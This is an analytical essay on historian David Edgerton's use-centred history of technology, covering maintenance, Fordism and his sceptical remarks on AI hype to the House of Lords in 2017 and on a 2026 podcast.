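The German army moved largely by horse. Edward Tenner, in *The Shock of the Old* (London Review of Books, 2007), notes that it had 1.2 million horses in 1945 and had marched on Moscow with many more than Napoleon. According to Shapin, in *How uses, not innovations, drive human technology*, one American mountain division used more than 10,000 horses and mules in Italy. Edgerton writes that the horse contributed more to Nazi conquest than the V-2 did. This is true, but the comparison is too easy, because Germany first used the V-2 in combat after its conquests were over. By his own test, the right comparison is with the lorry, and without it the 1.2 million figure shows how much the army used horses but not how much they mattered.

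### Repair, and machines in poor countries

Most engineers have always spent their time running and maintaining things that already exist. Malaria in India shows what can happen when upkeep fails. The country had 75 million cases in 1951, but spraying with the insecticide DDT, which began in 1953, cut the number to 50,000 by 1961. DDT was popular because it was cheap and quick and needed little follow-up, but this also meant that nobody was watching closely enough when new outbreaks came. By the late 1970s India had perhaps 50 million cases again, and the World Health Organization went back to methods that DDT had supposedly made obsolete.

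Maintenance is most visible in poor countries. Shapin drew attention to the vast vehicle-repair districts of Ghana, which John Powell described in *The Survival of the Fitter* (1995). Cars and lorries arrive second-hand from rich countries and at first decay. Local mechanics then rework them, cutting new gaskets from old rubber and making fuses from scrap copper wire, until constant repair can keep them going more or less for ever.

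Edgerton calls techniques like these "creole", meaning that people move them from where they began to places where they are used more widely. Millions of families have built their own houses in shanty towns, and he counts these as new and modern, however poor. Tenner gives another example, the bullock cart, which is hard to regard as a relic because India had twice as many in 1981 as at independence in 1947. The country's animals still supplied more power than all its engines.

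The idea has political implications. Edgerton's *Creole technologies and global histories* opens with a line by the Uruguayan writer Eduardo Galeano that the goddess Technology does not speak Spanish. Historians in much of the world similarly hear that their countries have no technology to write about. This is nearly true if technology means invention, but absurd if it means what people use.

### The word "technology"

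By 2021 Edgerton had gone from being wary of the word "technology" to calling for its abandonment. He made the case most fully in an interview with two design scholars, published as Edgerton, Palmarola and Álvarez Caselli's *Some Problems with the Concept of 'Technology' in Design* (2021). He argued that people use "technology" as if it covered everything made and every way of making it, but in practice they mean the early history of a few inventions that they expect to be important, nowadays mostly digital ones. This leaves out most inventions and nearly everything in use.

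Edgerton thinks the loose use of the word "technology" harms designers. A design school that wants more "technology" will buy computers, and may end up working less with steel, plastic, presses and workshops. He wants people to name the thing they mean. If "technology" means the things we all use, for example, it would be ridiculous to say that women use less of it than men. A historian who asks about women and particular machines can find real differences. Weapons have stayed almost entirely male, while cars have become much less so and lorries have not.

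The advice is good for historians, but it will not correct the fault he complains of, since a history of machines can still cover only the first of each kind. "Things", the word he prefers, is hardly more precise, but he seems to like it because nobody claims that things are about to change everything. He objects to the word "technology" because it makes many separate objects, with separate owners, sound like one force acting on history.

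### What the critics said

Reviewers mostly liked the book. Shapin called it "a provocative, concise, and elegant exercise in intellectual Protestantism" that nailed its theses to the door of a church of hype. Thomas P. Hughes, the leading American historian of electrical power, reviewed it for the journal *Isis*. Oxford University Press Canada quotes him as saying that it "has a provocative thesis that will stimulate considerable discussion" and that professors would surely set it for their students. Publishers choose flattering quotations, and these don't show whether Hughes agreed with the book. He had reason to disagree, because Edgerton had described Hughes's *American Genesis* in his theses as a history of invention and development, not of American technology.

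The anthropologist Robert McC. Adams was more worried. His review in American Scientist (2007) called the book "pathbreaking" but troubling, because Edgerton left out patents and said little about incentives to invent or how markets select among inventions. Adams accepted that most invention happens far from university laboratories. He still thought that somebody has to judge ideas with the long term in mind, and that quantum mechanics and the double helix had set standards of thought far beyond their own fields.

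In a 2021 interview, Edgerton said that patents reward novelty rather than significance, that some industries patent far more than others, and that most patents never earn back the cost of registering them. These are good reasons not to use patents to measure invention, but Adams was asking about incentives. The book has a gap there, because showing that a machine took forty years to pay off doesn't explain why anyone kept paying for it.

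Tenner also thought Edgerton had avoided the question of whether the techniques being promised at the time would eventually arrive, and noted that poor villagers in India and Africa were already making cheap calls on mobile phones. He defended hype, up to a point, as a way of keeping up morale and investment when most new ideas fail. But he also gave a counterexample from the 1950s, when Churchill's adviser Lord Cherwell successfully argued against modernising the railways because he expected helicopters or something like them to make rail less important.

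Both reviews reflect a worry that counting what people use today will miss a technique whose effects come late. Edgerton had seen this problem, and he writes that the rocket and the atomic bomb, both poor value in 1945, made "a certain sort of sense" once the hydrogen bomb had made warheads vastly more destructive. Economists distinguish between what is efficient now and what will be more efficient over time, and he accepts that his two wartime examples show the danger of looking only at a technique's early years. He can add that this danger is greater for historians of innovation, who habitually stop at the early years. The long delay before electricity raised American productivity is a finding about how electricity was used.

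This argument works as a defence of Edgerton's history, and the electric car is a fair test of it. Tenner wrote in 2007 that short range had so far doomed the electric car commercially, and a count made then would have found almost none. Edgerton's book had already recorded that electric cars made up about 20 per cent of Berlin's motor taxis between 1907 and 1918, and noted that they were making a comeback. They now sell in the millions. A history of use can cover the taxis, the long gap and the return, but a minister in 2006 could not have used it to decide whether to put money into batteries.

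That matters because much of Edgerton's advice to ministers is to expect less from innovation. His best reply is that most new techniques fail, so a society has to reject most of what inventors offer, and "resistance" to new technology is just ordinary choice. This is a sensible rule for most cases, but it gives no way to recognise the exceptions.

Bruce Sterling, the science fiction writer, complained in Strange Horizons that Edgerton challenged conventional analysis much more often than he did any analysis of his own. Nearly two decades later, Raven (2026), in *shock therapy for the hype hustle*, made a similar point more sympathetically. He would lock every technology pundit and policymaker in a room until they had read the book, but he warned that enjoying it takes a high tolerance for pedantry and that Edgerton rejects one history without offering another. Raven considers this an advantage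 because it leaves other writers free to fill the gap. The 2019 edition offers a theme for a replacement, though not yet a history, in its claim, which Raven quotes, that "the characteristic feature of our age has not been innovation but imitation".

### A global history of production

Edgerton's project at the Wissenschaftskolleg zu Berlin, a global history of production, seems to be his attempt to write the missing history. He wants it to cover farms and homes as well as factories. His outline gives no date for the book.

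Edgerton thinks most scholars overestimate how well they know the history of production. He thinks they know a few labels, such as the "second industrial revolution" and "mass production", which they repeat so often that nobody checks them. He is particularly surprised by the Marxists, whose whole theory rests on production. In his view they have written nothing important about it since *Capital*, apart from some work on the labour process in the 1970s and 1980s.

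His main example is "Fordism", the term scholars use for the economy of the mid-twentieth century. They take that economy to have rested on mass production, above all on the continuous assembly line, which the Ford company pioneered in 1913 and 1914. In the usual account, the line stands for mechanisation and automation, and for the dull, degraded work that came with them. Edgerton argued against this account in an October 2024 talk titled "The History of Production is More or Less Bunk", after Henry Ford's remark about history.

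Edgerton argues that the assembly line shows what engineers could not mechanise. Ford's line at River Rouge, near Detroit, is much as it was in the 1930s and still needs many people to put a car together. The work around it has changed completely, and machining an engine or making steel or plastic no longer takes many workers. If the line had been at the forefront of mechanisation, it should have been among the first places to lose its workers. Ford and his publicists did not emphasise the line, and credited the company's success to other things that historians have neglected. Edgerton's argument extends an earlier debunking by Williams and colleagues.

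If he is right, scholars have named an age of mechanisation after one of the jobs that were not mechanised. An example in Tenner's review illustrates where the gains could come from. In the 1880s Jan Matzeliger built a machine for one step in shoemaking, shaping the upper and fixing it to the sole, which raised a worker's output from 50 shoes a day to 700.

One weakness of the argument is that a technique can matter a great deal without mechanising anything. A moving line brings the work to the worker and sets the pace, so it might have raised output a lot even though every task on it stayed manual. Edgerton also maintains that the line was unimportant, but the fact that people still do the work shows only that the line is a bad symbol of automation. *The Shock of the Old* supplies the right test, which is to compare Ford's output with what the same workers could have assembled from the same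 machine-made parts without a moving line. The case against Fordism needs a figure for that difference.

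## What Edgerton has said about artificial intelligence

Edgerton has written no book on artificial intelligence (AI) and does not present himself as an expert on it. He has discussed it when asked, mostly by commenting on how other people talk about it. He gave his fullest statement on 19 December 2017 to a committee of the House of Lords, the upper chamber of the British Parliament. The Lords had appointed the committee that June to consider the economic, ethical and social implications of AI, and this session was about "public narratives", the stories people tell about the subject.

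Two other professors gave evidence with him. Peter McOwan, of Queen Mary University of London, did research on AI and social robots. David Spiegelhalter, the president of the Royal Statistical Society, had worked on statistical methods for AI earlier in his career.

### Old speeches about new machines

Lord Clement-Jones, chairman of the Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, asked Edgerton which stories about AI were dominant and whether they were accurate. Edgerton's reply, recorded in the committee's *Collated Oral Evidence Volume*, was about the "fourth industrial revolution", a phrase he thought the World Economic Forum had recently made popular, with AI as the revolution's main novelty. The American sociologist Harry Elmer Barnes had already announced a fourth industrial revolution in 1948, which atomic energy and supersonic transport were about to bring. In the 1960s Barnes decided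 that the fourth had begun in 1935 and that the world was now in its fifth.

Edgerton suggested that people could get past such stories by learning how unoriginal they are. Clement-Jones called this "quite an intellectual approach". Edgerton said it could also be practical, and read aloud a passage from Harold Wilson, speaking in 1963, the year before he became prime minister. Wilson claimed that computers already had powers of memory and judgement far beyond any human being's. He said change was reaching white-collar professions faster than engineering, because wage sheets were easier to program than an engineering job. He also said that machine tools could now reproduce themselves, and that if man did not take control, "the machines are going to assert their control over man". Edgerton told the committee to assume, unless it had evidence to the contrary, that most talk of this kind was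 "reheated nonsense from a hundred years ago".

This is a sensible rule about who has to produce the evidence. But while Wilson was far off on judgement and on self-reproducing machine tools, he was right about payroll, which was among the first office jobs that firms gave to computers. A forecast that failed in 1963 can also come true later, because machines improve even if people keep making the same claims about them. Edgerton's reading showed that the excitement of 2017 was poor evidence about AI, but it did not show that AI would disappoint.

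Spiegelhalter offered a closer precedent, the massive claims he had heard thirty years earlier for "expert systems", programs meant to reproduce a specialist's reasoning. He called those claims "utter puff". He wanted to keep the term "artificial intelligence" for machines with general intelligence, though he found the recent work on machine learning extraordinary. McOwan agreed that people used the term too freely and said that current AI only found patterns in data.

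The three disagreed more about what to do. McOwan and Spiegelhalter wanted researchers to spend more time with journalists and the public. Edgerton thought it "far too easy to blame the media", and asked why supposed experts talked about AI and other novelties in an "extremely crude, ahistorical, unanalytical evidence-free way". He also warned that treating one technique as the driver of social change makes the people who understand it the authorities on society. He apologised to his fellow witnesses for saying so, and McOwan said he completely agreed.

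At the end, Baroness Grender asked each witness for one recommendation. The transcript attributes to Spiegelhalter a reply that blames the elite, not the public, for misunderstanding technical change. The reply is probably Edgerton's, because he had made the same point earlier, the transcript records no other recommendation from him, and Spiegelhalter gave a different one, on data literacy, a moment later.

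### Who gets to choose

Grender had said parliamentarians were responsible for preparing a future generation to "embrace change". Edgerton rejected this, saying that Parliament should give people choices and that nobody should educate the public for a future "that we already know is going to exist".

Viscount Ridley asked why the public welcomes some techniques, such as mobile phones, and opposes others, such as shale gas. Edgerton replied that only a tiny minority of techniques ever cause controversy, and repeated his view that people have to reject most of them anyway. Spiegelhalter answered more directly that people accept what they feel they benefit from. His example was microwave ovens, which frightened people in the 1970s about as much as nuclear power stations did but became accepted because they were useful, and he expected AI to become accepted for the same reason.

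Edgerton objected that this kind of answer looks only at the final consumer, when firms and governments make many of the technical choices. He thought government research programmes and competition between companies together almost certainly did not produce the best techniques. He wanted the country to decide collectively what machines it wanted and who should control them, as it had partly done after 1945. When the Bishop of Oxford asked for an ethical framework, Edgerton warned that ethics can be "a way of not talking about them economically and politically".

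Edgerton's arguments do not depend on AI being unimportant. His case for public choice would be stronger if the enthusiasts were right about AI, because a country has more reason to argue about who controls a powerful machine. In 2017 he objected most firmly to the idea that AI's future was already settled.

### Jobs, driverless cars and British strengths

He also thought AI's effects would be modest. When Baroness Bakewell asked whether people should worry about their jobs, Edgerton said it would be a disservice to tell parents that AI would determine whether their children could find work. People had said much the same about aeroplanes, space rockets and information technology, he argued, but each new technique has a small effect compared with the whole economy. He expected Brexit to matter more than AI for children's prospects. Bakewell objected that automatic cars would put every taxi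 and lorry driver out of work. Edgerton replied, "If we have them," and said he saw good arguments for buses, trains, walking and cycling instead.

Edgerton's claim about small effects fits Robert Fogel's low estimate of the effect of American railways. The claim depends on AI being one technique among many, comparable in scope to the railway. People who expect far more from AI usually expect it to do many kinds of work at once and to take on new kinds as it improves. If they are right, the average effect of past techniques, which each did a limited range of jobs, is a poor guide to the effect of AI. Edgerton gave the committee no reason to think that AI's range would stay limited, though in 2017 past experience supported his view.

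Ridley then asked for a case in which excitement about a technique had misled Britain. Edgerton said the country would have been better off without Concorde or the advanced gas-cooled reactor, a British design of nuclear power station. He added that Britain had arguably trained too many scientists and engineers, since so many went to work in the City.

Edgerton was also cautious about national advantage. When Lord Swinfen asked whether it was useful to talk about an AI "arms race" between countries, he replied, "Yes and no." There was some competition, he said, but Britain might be able to use AI without having invented it. He had once looked into the claim that Britain was uniquely strong in the biosciences and found five or six rich countries at about the same level. He guessed that AI was similar but said he did not know. When Lord Hollick asked about Britain's strengths in AI, Edgerton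 said he could not answer, while McOwan pointed to a strong community of machine-learning researchers.

*AI in the UK* (2018), a report by the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, quoted Edgerton's warning against making people accept changes "dictated from above". The committee concluded that the government should not try to promote an entirely positive view of AI. It also noted the field's history of boom and bust, and said many of the hopes and fears about AI at the time were "out of kilter with reality".

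But in the same conclusion the committee told the government to build "public trust and confidence" in how to use AI. Edgerton had said the aim should be knowledge and understanding, and that trust should be kept for agencies that had earned it. Elsewhere the committee wrote that all political parties must be ready to "embrace and direct" the changes AI would bring. It also found Britain well placed to be among the world's leaders in developing AI, the kind of claim he had advised it to examine hard.

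### "Very largely hype"

Edgerton returned to the subject in June 2026 on *Generative Futures*, a podcast by Philip Bell, who used to work on policy at DeepMind. In the episode, *David Edgerton on Historical Analogies, Technology, and AI*, Bell asked whether historical comparisons help. He said that Americans tend to compare AI to the atomic bomb, while Chinese companies and officials prefer electricity. He added that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had called AI more profound than electricity or fire. Yann LeCun, formerly head of AI at Meta, had compared it to the printing press, and Alex Karp of the software company Palantir had compared it to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs.

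Edgerton largely dismissed the comparisons of AI to fire, electricity and the Manhattan Project. He thought electricity was a slightly richer comparison than the bomb, which people had already used for the Human Genome Project. He said that the men making these comparisons were speaking as figures from great enterprises and only wanted to say that AI would be big. He asked why they chose fire and not the wheel, or the Manhattan Project and not the B-29, the bomber that dropped the atomic bombs and whose programme cost even more. He said that nobody had done any research to arrive at the comparisons, and that they were "just a PR gambit" aimed at investors and at governments whose support the companies need.

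British ministers have heard large promises about AI. The New Statesman reported in April 2026 that Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's co-founder, had described to them a state transformed by AI. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, said in 2024 that AI could save the government £37 billion a year. In 2025 Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, spoke of a "£45bn jackpot", which would cut government borrowing by a third.

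Edgerton told Bell that the institute had asked AI about the future of AI, and that a machine asked that will only trawl through "all the rubbish that's online". He probably meant the institute's claim that AI could do 40 per cent of public-sector work. An opinion article in the Taipei Times (2024) criticised the institute for relying on ChatGPT for that claim. A chatbot's estimate is a weak basis for a budget, but it could still be roughly right. To find out, officials would have to measure what happened in offices that tried AI.

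Edgerton then went further than he had in 2017. He said a serious comparison was not yet possible because AI "hasn't had a major impact yet" and was for now "very largely hype". He thought it should instead be compared with earlier hype, and proposed nuclear power, whose promoters had said its electricity would be "too cheap to meter". It never was, and he thinks the world could easily have done without nuclear power. He added that nobody has used an atomic bomb in war since 1945.

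Edgerton's point about electricity follows his usual method, since other power stations could have supplied most of the power, but his point about the bomb does not. States have spent heavily on nuclear weapons for eighty years to threaten each other with them, and a historian of use, especially one who wrote *Warfare State*, would normally count that as use.

A larger problem is how he picks his cases. He first calls AI hype and then looks for other hype that failed, such as the promises that dynamite would end war and that aeroplanes would bring world peace, so his list can only contain disappointments. To learn how often hype is wrong, he would also need to include hyped techniques that did change a great deal, such as electricity. He partly conceded this when he told Bell that AI, like every new technique, will have no exact parallel in the past, and that the one lesson of history is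 that predictions are likely to be wrong. That lesson applies just as much to a prediction that AI will go the way of nuclear power. Raven reads *The Shock of the Old* as arguing that innovation is real but that futurology centred on technology is nonsense, a reading that gives no more support to pessimists about AI than to its salesmen.

### Use and capability

"Very largely hype" can mean that companies exaggerate to raise money or that the machines do not do much. Edgerton has good grounds for the first claim, but it does not imply the second, which needs evidence about AI itself.

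Edgerton's own method would begin with how many people use AI, and how often. AI was already in ordinary use by 2018, when the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence listed e-mail sorting, traffic forecasts on digital maps and checks for card fraud among its everyday uses. But wide use is weak evidence of importance, for the reason Edgerton gave with the paper clip. AI's importance depends on how much worse people would manage with simpler software or more clerks.

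Edgerton did not make this comparison when he told Bell that AI had not yet had a major impact. Even if he was right, a slow start does not mean the effect will stay small, as his own example of electricity in American industry shows.

Firmer evidence of what AI can do came in May 2026, when the news site The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning* that an internal OpenAI model had disproved a conjecture that the mathematician Paul Erdős made in 1946, about how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. On a use-centred test the result counts for little, because it is the first of its kind and does not show how many mathematicians work with AI or how much it helps them. But it is hard to reconcile with "very largely hype" if that means that the machines cannot do much, and it goes well beyond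 what McOwan described to the Lords in 2017.

Other critics have challenged such results directly. Gebru and Bender (2026), in *主張：「超知能」近づく？ AI企業の誇大宣伝にだまされるな*, an essay in the Japanese edition of *MIT Technology Review*, argue that the mathematical breakthroughs AI companies advertised that summer were less novel than they looked, and that the hacking incidents resulted from poor security. They also object to talk of "runaway" models because it shifts a company's responsibility onto its product. Edgerton dislikes the word "technology" for a similar reason. Unlike his remarks to Bell, their essay at least deals with particular results. But a proof that uses familiar methods can still settle a question that had been open for eighty years.

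Edgerton did not give his views on AI alignment (the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend) or on the risk that AI could cause a catastrophe, either to the Lords or in his discussion of analogies and forecasts with Bell. He came closest when he read out Wilson's line about machines taking control, as an example of old rhetoric. When Bell mentioned that Americans see AI as an existential threat, Edgerton responded only to the part of the remark about the atomic bomb.
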